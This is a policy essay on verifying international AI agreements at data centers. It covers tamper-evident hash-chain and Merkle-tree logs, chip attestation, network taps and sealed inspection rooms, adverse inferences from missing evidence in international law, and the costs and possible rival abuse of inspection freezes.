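An operator who controls a whole site can delete its logs within minutes, and no freeze order physically prevents that. Since at least 1991, cryptographers have worked on tamper-evident logs, which let outsiders detect later changes or deletions but not prevent them. The basic method works well and takes few resources, but it protects only what the log contained in the first place, and that limit causes most of the difficulty at AI data centers.

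### A chain of four entries

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a single word or a 14-terabyte checkpoint. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, or roughly ten billion years at 10<sup>21</sup> attempts per second.

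If an operator hashes each log entry separately, it can delete an entry along with its hash and leave no trace. In a hash chain, the computer instead hashes each entry together with the previous entry's hash. The hashes in this example are invented and only four characters long.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:00, job A starts on 512 chips | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. 09:10, job B starts on 8,000 chips | a40b | 53c8 |
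| 3. 09:20, job A ends | 19d5 | 0b6e |
| 4. 09:30, job B ends | e2f7 | d19a |

Suppose the operator later edits the second entry to read 80 chips. The first hash stays the same, but the second becomes 53c8. The third and fourth hashes also change, even though the text of those entries doesn't, because the computer calculates each hash partly from the one before it. If the operator edits the text but leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch at the second entry. Deleting that entry would also change every hash after it.

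The operator can get around this by recalculating the whole chain, which takes a fraction of a second. The new chain is consistent, and an inspector who sees only that version can't tell an older one existed. The operator could also cut off the fourth entry, which leaves a valid chain of three. Both tricks fail if someone else already has a copy of the original final hash, e2f7.

### Proving one entry in a million

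To check a chain, an inspector has to recalculate it entry by entry. That is slow for a long log and shows the inspector every job the data center ran.

A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented, avoids both problems. The computer hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, called the root. A million entries take 20 rounds of pairing, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million.

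To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator gives the inspector the entry and one neighboring hash from each round. That makes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A log with a billion entries would need only 30 hashes. The inspector combines the entry's hash with the first neighboring hash, then the result with the second, and so on to the last. If the final result matches a root the inspector already holds, the entry was in the log when the operator calculated that root.

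The inspector learns nothing about the other entries, as long as the operator mixed a random number into each one before hashing it. Otherwise the inspector could guess the wording of a short entry, hash the guess and see whether the hashes matched.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tree-based log that outside auditors can check without trusting its keeper. They can demand proof that a particular entry is still there, or that the keeper has only added to the log since the version they saw last week. Both proofs stay short as the log grows. In tests, the system recorded more than 1,750 events per second and carried out more than 8,000 audits per second. That is about 150 million events a day, which is probably plenty for a list of jobs but far too few for every packet on a data center's network. Auditors have to request the proofs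 for tampering to be detected.

### Who holds the digest?

The idea of leaving a hash with an outsider came from the problem of proving when a digital document was created or last changed, which is hard because a computer can rewrite a file without leaving marks. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* proposed stamping the data instead of the disk or paper that holds it. Users would send a hash to a time-stamping service, so the service would never see the document. Links between the stamps would make it hard to insert a false one later.

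Haber and Stornetta wanted to make back-dating infeasible even if the timestamping service was corrupt. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, a later paper by Just, showed that a user and the service could still back-date a stamp in the 1991 scheme by working together. Publishing the hashes widely makes this much harder. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the *New York Times*. To rewrite an old record unnoticed, a forger would have to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

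A data center could do something similar with its job log. Suppose it sends the latest root every ten minutes to a treaty organization and several rival governments. A year of these roots would take up less than two megabytes. If the operator sent its last root at 12:00 and receives notice of an inspection at 12:07, it can secretly rewrite seven minutes of the log, and it can never rewrite more than ten. It can still delete older entries, but it can't replace them with false ones.

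For those older entries, it no longer matters much whether inspectors take nine hours or five days to reach the site, because a false version would fail the check either way. An ordinary freeze order can't provide this protection, since it takes effect only when notice is given and relies on the operator to obey.

The recipients must be outsiders whom the operator cannot pressure or bribe. They also need to compare the roots they receive, because an operator could keep two versions of the log and send one version's root to Washington and the other's to Beijing. If a root doesn't arrive at 12:10, the recipients will notice, although the cause may just be a broken cable.

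*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect earlier log entries from an intruder who takes over the machine that keeps the log. The machine uses a secret key to authenticate each entry, then puts the key through a one-way function to get the next key and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds the noon key but cannot work out the 11 o'clock key, so he cannot forge the 11 o'clock entries or remove them undetected. Someone elsewhere keeps the first key and can use it to check the whole log.

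This works well against a burglar, but in an inspection the suspect owns the machine and could have kept a copy of the first key from the start. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey acknowledged this sort of limit, saying that such logs work only if "the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

### What a perfect log still misses

A hash chain does not show whether a log entry was true when it was recorded. If the operator records a forbidden training run as protein research, the chain will prove only that the entry has not changed since that day.

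The log also can't reveal a job that nobody recorded. Such a job leaves no gap in the chain, just as a banker's private WhatsApp conversation leaves no gap in the bank's e-mail archive.

A hash can't restore what the operator deleted. In the earlier invented case, a data center's software had already erased the first 12 days of logs from a suspected 21-day run. Roots sent to outsiders would prove that those logs had once existed, but not what they contained. If an employee had smuggled out a copy, inspectors could still use the hashes to check whether it was genuine.

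The first two limits are harder to deal with at a data center than in Certificate Transparency, the largest public use of these trees. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. It uses Merkle trees as Crosby and Wallach described (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*). Anyone can read the entries, so a bank can search for certificates issued in its name and spot a false one. A data center's job log would be secret, and outsiders would see only hashes. Inspectors would therefore need some other way to find false or missing entries, and the proposals for AI are mostly attempts to provide one.

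### Are the entries true?

In 2023, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that AI chips produce evidence that an operator would find hard to fake. At random times, a chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) would hash the piece of the model in the chip's memory. The firmware could store the hash on the chip, in memory that only it can write to, or send the hash to an outside server and keep the chip idle until the server confirmed receipt.

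The operator would later have to produce the matching piece of the model and records of a training run that leads to it. Each piece contains millions or billions of numbers, so making up an innocent run that ended in exactly those numbers would probably be very hard.

Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, confirm their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for physical tampering. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100 chips, each taking a snapshot every ten days on average, and the limit is 10<sup>25</sup> operations. By Shavit's calculation, about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of at least twice the limit within a month of its end. Ten million faster chips worldwide would require about 232,000 inspections a year. Shavit thought 232 inspectors could manage that, slightly fewer than the IAEA employed in 2021.

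The design depended on security features that many chips already on the market lacked. It also had to exempt some chips, because the same hardware runs climate models and other work unrelated to AI. An operator could try to hide a forbidden run on the exempt chips.

Later proposals rely more on repeating a sample of the recorded work. An operator might prepare false records that pass this test, as the earlier discussion of checkpoints explained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests making the operator use a verifiably random starting point and data order, which defeats any trick that needs carefully ordered data. Inspectors could also test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data logged just before it, since models tend to memorize the data they have seen most recently. Researchers have tested these defenses only in limited experiments. A random order fixed in advance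 also doesn't work when the model generates its own training data as it goes, as in some reinforcement learning.

Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the recorded work. If a fraction p of it is false and they check n random samples, their chance of finding at least one false sample is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Cankaya points out that this chance does not depend on the size of the data center. When 1 percent of the work is false, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false sample.

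The forbidden run in the earlier example took about 28 hours on 10,000 H100s, which is 1.3 percent of a 90-day period. If inspectors sampled 300 moments of chip time from that period, they would have about a 98 percent chance of sampling the run at least once. They would still need to recognize the false record when they repeated the work. Sampling is much less likely to find something small. If one entry in a million is false, 3,000 random checks have only a 0.3 percent chance of including it.

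### Did anything go unrecorded?

Each chip could sign a certificate for every job it runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several ways to stop an operator from omitting a certificate unnoticed. The chip could keep a permanent count, for instance by burning fuses that nobody can restore. If the counter reads 42 and the operator hands over 41 certificates, one is missing. The chip could also limit its own functions unless an outsider confirmed that the certificate had arrived.

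The counter would reveal a missing certificate even at a site with no outside connection. But inspectors would have to trust the chip, which the suspect's own country may have designed. Ordinary chips' security features have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If inspectors found a flaw that software could not fix, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

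Inspectors could instead use compute accounting to check that the listed jobs fill the chips' time, but an operator could defeat this check by padding the log. An operator that claims to have run a harmless job three times but ran it only once frees two-thirds of the claimed computing time for secret work. Inspectors would have to look for near-duplicate jobs and for code full of calculations whose results are never used.

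#### Watching the cables

A network tap is a separate device that copies the data passing through a cable, usually without interrupting it. A tap doesn't rely on the AI chips, and engineers can add one to an existing data center. Because full recordings of the traffic are so large, a tap would have to keep only a random sample or process the data as it passed.

Cankaya's 2026 design deals with this by sending only hashes to the inspectors:

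1. A tap at the edge of a group of servers hashes each batch of data going in or out, without interpreting it.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fiber that splits in two, so the operator and the inspectors receive the same ones. The operator recalculates them to make sure that the tap has not leaked anything else.
3. The operator keeps the original data, or enough information to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each stretch of hashes represents.
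4. At any later date, the inspectors can pick hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers in the same building.
5. At least three sets of computers there, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes and repeat the job. A short verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

If the operator cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. Inspectors can then establish a breach without knowing what the deleted data contained, although the data is not recovered. If the operator disconnects a tap, the hashes stop arriving.

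The design suits machines that answer users' requests better than machines that train models. A small group of servers can answer requests on its own, so the taps need to monitor only the cables around it. For training, the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or monitor the much faster links inside it.

The operator must also have no other way to move data, such as a hidden cable, a radio signal or the power line. Cankaya thinks it is more realistic to hold hidden channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years. But the same channel could carry about 125 characters of text per second, enough to secretly ask a model questions and read the answers.

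#### Watching the room

Somebody therefore has to watch the equipment as well as the data. Onni Aarne's talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* starts with attestation, where a device proves to an outsider what it is and what software it runs. Chips can already use attestation to show that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Aarne would extend it to the whole building, adding door controls and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access.

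A sealed camera could chain the hashes of its footage, as other logs can, so that nobody could cut an hour from the middle unnoticed. The hashes would not reveal that somebody had put a photograph of an empty corridor in front of the lens. Overlapping cameras and occasional visits would make that trick more likely to be caught.

In a simpler version, inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips, and installing cameras to check that the declared chips stay there, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

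Cameras and taps don't help at an undeclared site, because nobody will have installed them there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes addressing this by tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

### Where would the checking happen?

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that rival governments would build and guard together. The operator's machines would first commit to their data by producing hashes, using either security features in the chips or special network equipment. The operator would later reveal the data inside the neutral center, where software would test it without showing it to either side.

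Cankaya prefers a sealed room in each data center, so that secrets never leave the operator's premises, even in encrypted form. That means guarding many rooms against spies, while a neutral center would need guards in only one place but would be a very attractive target. I don't think anyone can settle this by analysis alone. A government that refused to send its models to a neutral center might accept a sealed room on its own premises.

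Harack and colleagues also suggest using both the chips and the network equipment. A cheat would then have to defeat both, which is an advantage when neither is fully trustworthy.

### What has anyone built?

The cryptographic parts are in everyday use, as Surety and Certificate Transparency show, and so are taps. Cankaya recounts that the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, time-stamp and store trading traffic. Engineers have not yet shown that such equipment would withstand a government that owns the building and wants to cheat.

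Early versions of some of the AI-specific parts exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that developers have released a limited open-source version of signed job certificates. The UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features in existing chips.

Cankaya has demonstrated exact re-running on a small model, Qwen3 4B. AI chips round their results slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, so even an honest re-run can fail to match the original. The demonstration used software that imitates this rounding on other hardware. The operator has to record a few settings, but only the batch size (the number of requests the chips process together) changes from moment to moment.

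Zero-knowledge proofs would instead remove the need for a sealed room by letting an operator prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Cankaya treats them as a backup because they are slow. One system took 803 seconds on a single A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. The model can process that many tokens in about a second.

Nobody appears to have built a complete system and tested it against attack. Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that hashes traffic at full speed in fixed circuits, as the design requires. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls it "an unsolved problem" to prove from tapped traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code. By Cankaya's account, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely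 simple devices.

Harack and colleagues think that monitoring equipment outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects most verification methods to need years of research. The longer estimate seems safer for a complete system, because testers need time to try to break it. A government that needs something sooner could still ask for a hash chain of scheduler records, with a root sent abroad every ten minutes. This needs no new hardware, and a cheat would at least have to falsify the log while the forbidden job was running, before knowing what inspectors would ask.

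### What if the cryptography weakens?

Many of these designs also use digital signatures. A chip or tap signs a hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check which device signed it. Most signature methods rely on different mathematics from hashes, so they could fail while the hashes remain secure.

A large enough quantum computer could forge RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two most common kinds, with a method Peter Shor published in 1994. ML-DSA, a newer US standard, relies on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently, but nobody has proved it. A signature made today may therefore stop being trustworthy while inspectors still need the log.

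If somebody learned to forge a device's signature, they could rewrite an old log and re-sign it, and the signature alone would not reveal the change. An operator could also disown a genuine record by claiming somebody else forged it. Both problems would affect the job certificates and attestations that chips sign.

A hash chain would hold up much better if a foreign party already held its root. Altering the log would change the root, and a forged signature wouldn't hide the mismatch. Haber and Stornetta explain in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that their scheme depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values remaining available. Quantum computers would weaken hash functions only modestly, and longer hashes can compensate. New logs could also use hash-based signatures, for which the United States already has a standard.

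An old log can remain useful as evidence if the operator re-stamps it before its original cryptography is broken. To do this, the operator hashes the log together with its signatures and stamps, using a function that is still secure, and gives the new hash to outsiders. Suppose the operator does this in December 2026 for a log it signed in 2024, and somebody learns to forge the old signatures in 2028. A forger could then produce a false log with a convincing 2024 signature, but could not show that outsiders had received its hash in 2026. If the operator waits until 2028 to re-stamp the log, the new stamp proves only that the log existed in 2028.

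Hash functions also become less secure over time. Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper cites MD4, a hash function that a cryptographer broke within about five years. When a hash function starts to look weak, the operator has to hash the full contents again with a stronger one, and inspectors should check a sample against the old roots while those are still reliable. The outsiders hold only the roots, so they can't do the rehashing for the operator, and nobody can do it for a log the operator has already deleted.

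## What may be concluded when evidence is missing?

Inspectors can use a hash held abroad to detect that a log is missing, but they can't recover the log from it, so they still have to decide what to conclude from its absence. Courts sometimes draw an adverse inference, which means they conclude that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep it.

### Two reasons to assume the worst

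People rarely destroy evidence that would help them, so if an operator wipes its log an hour after receiving notice of an inspection, the log was probably incriminating. A judge who assumes it was is reasoning from probability.

Judges also assume the worst about missing evidence so that no one gains by destroying it. If a missing log always left the case undecided, an operator with an incriminating log would benefit from deleting it.

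Both reasons apply to a deliberate wipe, but only one applies to an accidental loss. Suppose a burst cooling pipe floods the servers that store the log. The pipe would have burst whatever jobs the site had been running, so the flood gives an inspector no grounds to conclude that the site ran a forbidden one. A penalty may still be justified, because an operator that faces none for careless storage has little reason to keep a second copy.

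The reasons also lead to different results when someone recovers the evidence. IFF's WhatsApp messages were recovered, so nobody had to guess what they said, but the European Commission still fined the company for deleting them.

American federal courts require proof of intent before they infer that lost electronic data was unfavorable to the party that lost it, which keeps the inference close to reasoning about probabilities. *Document Production and Sanctions in the IBA Rules* (2024), an article on arbitration, criticizes the inference as "anti-epistemic", meaning that it hinders the search for truth, and would treat it as a punishment in at least some cases.

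It would help if a treaty treated bad record-keeping as a separate violation from secretly training a forbidden model, because a government might accept a fine for the first but would fight a finding that it had done the second.

### What a gap does to the odds

How far a gap should raise suspicion depends on how often innocent sites have gaps too. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 percent chance that a site broke the agreement. They also think that a guilty site would have a gap in its log 80 percent of the time, and an innocent one 5 percent of the time. Then they find a gap. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the new chance of guilt:

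(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 64%

It may be easier to picture 1,000 such sites, of which 100 are guilty.

| Chance of a gap at an innocent site | Guilty sites with gaps | Innocent sites with gaps | Chance that a site with a gap is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 40% | 80 | 360 | 18% |

The guilty sites are the same in both rows. If gaps are common at innocent sites, a site with a gap is probably innocent. Even in the first row, where 64 percent of sites with gaps are guilty, inspectors who accused every such site would be wrong more than a third of the time.

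The result also depends on the starting figure. If satellite photographs or a defector had already raised the chance of guilt to 50 percent, a gap would raise it to 94 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second. But inspectors must not count the gap twice. If they became suspicious only because hashes stopped arriving, they should start with their estimate from before that happened.

"Innocent" here means innocent of this particular violation. An operator might wipe a log to hide a customer's secrets, a security breach or an embarrassing waste of money. Iraq was hiding things, and many people mistakenly concluded that it had a large stockpile of weapons, when it probably did not.

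The 80 percent chance of a gap at a guilty site could also change. If every gap brought a severe penalty, a competent cheat would falsify the log instead of deleting it. If that chance fell to 5 percent, the same as at an innocent site, inspectors could infer nothing about guilt from a gap. The rule might still be useful, because a falsified log would have to pass checks against power records and repeated calculations, but inspectors could no longer treat a complete log as reassuring.

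### How often do honest clusters lose data?

Large training clusters break down often. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 accelerators, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly three-quarters of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour.

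These figures are old and come from a single training run by one company. They also measure interruptions to training, not lost records. Meta could count the interruptions because its records of them survived, and a crashed job often leaves more log entries than one that runs normally.

Inspectors would need to know how often an interruption also destroys part of the log. If one interruption in 8,000 did so, a cluster with Meta's record would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one gap in the 54 days. At one in 800, the chance would be about 40 percent, and at one in 100, over 98 percent. So the two rows of the table could describe clusters that differ only in how well they protect their logs from crashes.

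A treaty should not penalize gaps in operators' logs until their normal rate has been measured. Operators could keep the required logs for a trial year without penalties and report every gap, which would show what is normal for each type of equipment. They would have some reason to exaggerate their failures, so inspectors should probably run a few of the logging systems themselves.

The length and timing of a gap matter too. The forbidden run in the earlier example took about 28 hours on 10,000 H100s, so a single three-minute gap couldn't hide it. Meta's automated systems handled all but three of its interruptions without significant manual work, which suggests most innocent gaps would be short. A 30-hour gap across a whole hall, in the week the accuser named, would therefore be much stronger evidence than the 5 percent figure implies.

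A second log on separate equipment would make innocent gaps in the record rarer. If each log were down 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both would be down at the same time only 0.01 percent of the time. The true figure would be higher if a single event, such as a power failure, could stop both logs.

### The mines in the Corfu Channel

The International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) is still the starting point for deciding what to conclude when one state controls the evidence. On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not show who had laid the mines, because Albania controlled any evidence on shore.

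The Court held that Albania's control of the waters did not by itself create a presumption of responsibility or shift the burden of proof. But because a victim in Britain's position often can't get direct proof, the Court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

Britain met that test with two sets of facts. Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired toward British cruisers that May. After the explosions it protested to the United Nations about British ships in its waters, but not about the minefield, and it opened no investigation. The Court also sent naval experts to the coast, who calculated that laying the mines had taken at least two hours, with the nearest mine 500 meters from shore. On a moonless night they had a blacked-out ship sail past a lookout post at a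 monastery, and observers there could see and hear it. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, and held it responsible by eleven votes to five.

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice never found out who had laid the mines. Britain accused Yugoslavia of laying them with Albania's help, but the Court thought the evidence too weak for such a grave charge.

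The Court drew its conclusions mostly from what people had seen and measured, and much less from the lack of evidence. The comparable case at a data center would be a gap in the log during hours when the power company's meter showed the hall running at full load and the operator had declared no job that could account for it. A gap alone, at 64 percent, would leave plenty of room for reasonable doubt.

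Britain also withheld evidence. The Court asked for the ships' naval orders, which might have shown whether the ships were spying on Albanian defenses. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The Court drew no inference from the refusal and judged the voyage by what the ships had done, which it found lawful.

Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel against Albania's express wishes and cut 22 mines. Britain argued that it had to secure the mines before Albania or the minelayers could remove them. The Court rejected this argument because only powerful states could use a right to secure evidence this way, and it declared that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. Albania received no other remedy, and Britain still benefited from the evidence, since the minefield was central to the case against Albania.

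### Later courts and arbitrators

The Court has not been consistent since the Corfu judgment. *The International Court of Justice's Treatment of Circumstantial Evidence and Adverse Inferences* (Scharf and Day, 2012) contrasts that judgment with Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, in which the Court declined to draw such inferences although the circumstances looked similar. According to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, the Court and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea prefer to decide on other grounds when important evidence is missing.

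The blog describes a gentler way to handle state secrecy. In two maritime disputes, *Guyana v. Suriname* and *Chagos*, the arbitrators arranged for the tribunal or an expert to examine sensitive documents in private. This resembles managed access and leaves a government with less excuse for refusing, but it works only if the documents still exist.

In January 2020, early in The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar, the International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to protect evidence related to the case from destruction (Burma Campaign UK, *International Court of Justice*). Before the final judgment, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) urged the judges to weigh inferences from obstruction alongside satellite images and documents from the time.

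On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice found in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* that Myanmar had committed genocide. The judgment discusses Myanmar's failure to cooperate as part of weighing the evidence, and its compliance with the Court's 2020 order in a separate, later chapter. That is a sensible structure, but the compliance chapter came almost seven years after the order, far too late to save any evidence.

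Arbitrators have a more explicit rule in the International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020), which apply when the parties or the tribunal adopt them. If a party fails "without satisfactory explanation" to produce a document that the tribunal ordered, or one that the other side requested and the party did not object to in time, the tribunal may infer that the document would have hurt that party. The same rule covers other evidence, including testimony.

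A party can avoid having to produce a document by showing that it was probably lost or destroyed. As worded, that exception doesn't depend on who destroyed it. A tribunal could still find the explanation unsatisfactory, and it can make a party that acted in bad faith pay more of the costs. Political or commercial secrecy can also excuse a party if the tribunal finds it compelling, and a government running a secret data center would claim both.

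Arbitrators draw adverse inferences sparingly. *Adverse Inferences*, an article on investment disputes involving Middle Eastern states, reports that they are especially hesitant to draw them against governments. *A Legal Notion of Adverse Inference in WTO Case Law* (2024) explains that World Trade Organization adjudicators are sometimes cautious too, because an adverse inference can decide a whole case. A state that destroyed its logs could reasonably hope that an international tribunal would avoid drawing one and look for another way to decide.

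### Should a gap be a violation in itself?

A treaty could avoid this hesitation by making any unexplained gap in the records a violation. Nobody would have to prove why a log was missing or what it had contained. EU law already treats broken seals this way, as the E.ON case showed.

The main reason to count missing records against the operator without proof of motive is that motive is hard to prove against a government. The inspectors can't read its internal messages, and the engineer who deleted the log may be a state employee who will never testify. The operator is also the only party that can buy better storage or keep a second copy, so it makes some sense for it to bear the risk of loss.

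However, an automatic rule would apply to every site, including those that nobody suspects. If only 1 percent of sites were guilty, and gaps were as common as in the first row of the table, a site with a gap would have about a 14 percent chance of being guilty. About six out of seven violations under the rule would therefore be accidents. Governments would soon stop taking violations seriously, which would help the sites that were actually cheating.

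Outsiders could also cause violations. A rival's intelligence service might find it much easier to crash a logging server than to plant evidence of a forbidden training run. To clear itself, the victim would have to explain how the attackers got in, which it may not want to reveal to anyone, especially the rival. Guilty operators would also blame hackers, and inspectors might be unable to tell which claims were true.

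The word "unexplained" is meant to excuse evidence lost to accidents or sabotage, but applying it revives much of the argument about motive. Someone has to decide whether a burned-out disk is a good enough explanation when a cheat could have burned it out deliberately.

A better rule might punish the operator for mishandling a gap in the logs. The operator would have to report the gap within an hour, keep the broken equipment for inspectors, and pause training on the affected chips until logging resumed. A power meter outside the operator's control could give inspectors a rough check on the pause. A saboteur could still crash the server, but would find it harder to stop the operator from reporting the crash. Inspectors could then treat an unreported gap as a violation without claiming to know what the site had been running.

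The treaty could also allow a small amount of unlogged computing. A run at the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s, so an allowance of a tenth of that would be 28,000 chip-hours per quarter. A site with 10,000 chips could lose 2.8 hours of records for all its chips, but one with 100,000 chips could lose only 17 minutes. The allowance would have to cover all of a country's sites together, because otherwise ten sites could together leave a full run unlogged.

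## What would a freeze cost, and could rivals abuse it?

A freeze that stopped every chip at a large AI site for five days would cost tens of millions of dollars, while one that only blocked deletion might cost little more than the extra disks. A rival abusing the process gains more from triggering the more expensive kind.

### The price of an idle hour

Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators, each worth $2 an hour. Stopping them all would cost $200,000 an hour, or $2 million for ten hours. A freeze of 120 hours, the time a state can keep chemical weapons inspectors out of an undeclared site, would cost $24 million. A 15-minute pause to take a snapshot would cost $50,000.

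Current prices can be lower or much higher than $2. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks posted rental prices from 75 providers. In November 2026, the median on-demand price was $1.60 an hour for a group of models from 2020 through 2023, including the H100, and $5.45 an hour for a newer group that includes Nvidia's B200.

| Length of stop | At $1.60 | At $2 | At $5.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $40,000 | $50,000 | $136,000 |
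| 1 hour | $160,000 | $200,000 | $545,000 |
| 10 hours | $1.6 million | $2 million | $5.5 million |
| 120 hours | $19 million | $24 million | $65 million |

Prices vary widely around the medians. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists prices for the same chip from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. A customer renting 100,000 chips would probably negotiate a discount, so the top of that range is likely too high for a site this large.

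Prices can also change quickly. The investor Tunguz reported in April 2026 that renting a B200 chip cost $4.95 an hour, up from $2.31 six weeks earlier. A five-day stop at a site with 100,000 of these chips would have cost $28 million at the old price and $59 million at the new one.

Switching the chips off saves little on electricity. If each chip and its share of the cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the whole site saves about $10,000 an hour.

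**Interrupted services** could cost more than the idle chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put Anthropic's annualized revenue at over $25 billion in spring 2026, or about $68 million a day. If one site handled a fifth of such a company's business and no other site could take over, five days offline would interrupt about $68 million in sales. For a company running its own services, this figure replaces the rental value of the chips rather than adding to it. Some of the money would still come in, because many customers pay by the month. But the operator's accounts would not show the losses of a hospital or software company that relied on the service.

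**Restart losses** are probably small, though nobody appears to have published a figure for restarting after a freeze. An operator that saves a checkpoint every hour would lose half an hour of training on average if the chips stopped without warning. For a cluster of 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, that is $100,000 of computing time. If the operator could save a checkpoint first, it would lose almost nothing. Large clusters also crash often, so their operators have plenty of practice at restarting them.

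**Storage** is cheaper still. A run that saves a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour would produce 1,680 terabytes in five days. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, keeping all of it would cost about $34,000 a month. A site with 20 such runs would pay less than $700,000 a month, compared with $24 million for stopping all its chips for five days.

### What preservation costs in lawsuits

Lawsuits provide better evidence about the cost of preserving records, though the figures are still rough. Hubbard's *Preservation Costs Survey* (2014) collected responses from 128 US companies between 2011 and early 2014. It estimated an average cost of over $41 million a year for companies with more than 100,000 employees. For those with up to 1,000 employees, the estimate was about $12,500, counting only lost working time.

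Lost working time also made up $38.6 million of the estimate for the largest companies. Hubbard multiplied 1,333 legal matters by 185 employees under a litigation hold in each, then by three hours per employee and a wage of $52.20 an hour. The three hours came from interviews, and no company had a precise figure. If the true number were one hour, this part of the estimate would fall to $12.9 million.

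The companies chose whether to take part in the survey. The Civil Justice Reform Group, which represents lawyers at large corporations, paid for it while federal rule-makers were considering the changes that led to the current Rule 37(e). The group did not control the questions or see the answers, but its members stood to benefit from evidence that preservation was expensive.

The survey also found that, of the data they preserved, companies collected slightly less than half for use in a case. In six companies that supplied detailed records, 5 percent of legal matters accounted for more than half of all hold notices. Much of the burden therefore came from a few very broad holds, and a freeze order could reduce it considerably by naming the systems and dates it covers.

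In 2012, RAND published a study of electronic discovery, the exchange of digital evidence before trial. The study has no figure for preservation costs because most of the people interviewed at eight very large companies said their employers did not track them. All the interviewees said the costs were significant.

The study did obtain cost figures for producing evidence in 57 cases. Reviewing the documents typically accounted for 73 percent of the cost, processing them for 19 percent and collecting them for 8 percent. RAND cautioned that neither the companies nor the cases were a representative sample.

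A data center would probably need less employee time than these companies did, since one administrator can switch off deletion for a whole logging system. Reading the preserved records could still be expensive, as it was in RAND's cases, but inspectors would not have to read everything the operator kept.

### How could a rival use a freeze?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only governments can request a challenge inspection. If an AI treaty copied that rule, a company would have to work through a friendly government to get a competitor inspected, which might not be difficult. As Tucker explains, a government making a request under the Convention needs only a "concern" about a violation and does not have to reveal its sources. A company could tip off its government about a competitor's data center, and the competitor might never learn who did it.

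A rival could most easily abuse a freeze by timing its request to do the most damage. Tunguz observes that jumps in B200 prices coincided with major model launches, so a freeze just before a launch would idle the chips when they were worth most. It could also leave the inspected company without enough computing power to serve new customers. A request in the middle of a training run would delay the run by up to five days. Making either request would cost the accusing company almost nothing.

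A rival might instead want information. In a chemical weapons inspection, the host has to give the team a map of all the structures on the site. With a map of a data center, a chip count and details of the power supply, a competitor would know how much computing the company had and how easily it could expand. A freeze could add a list of the jobs running when the company received notice.

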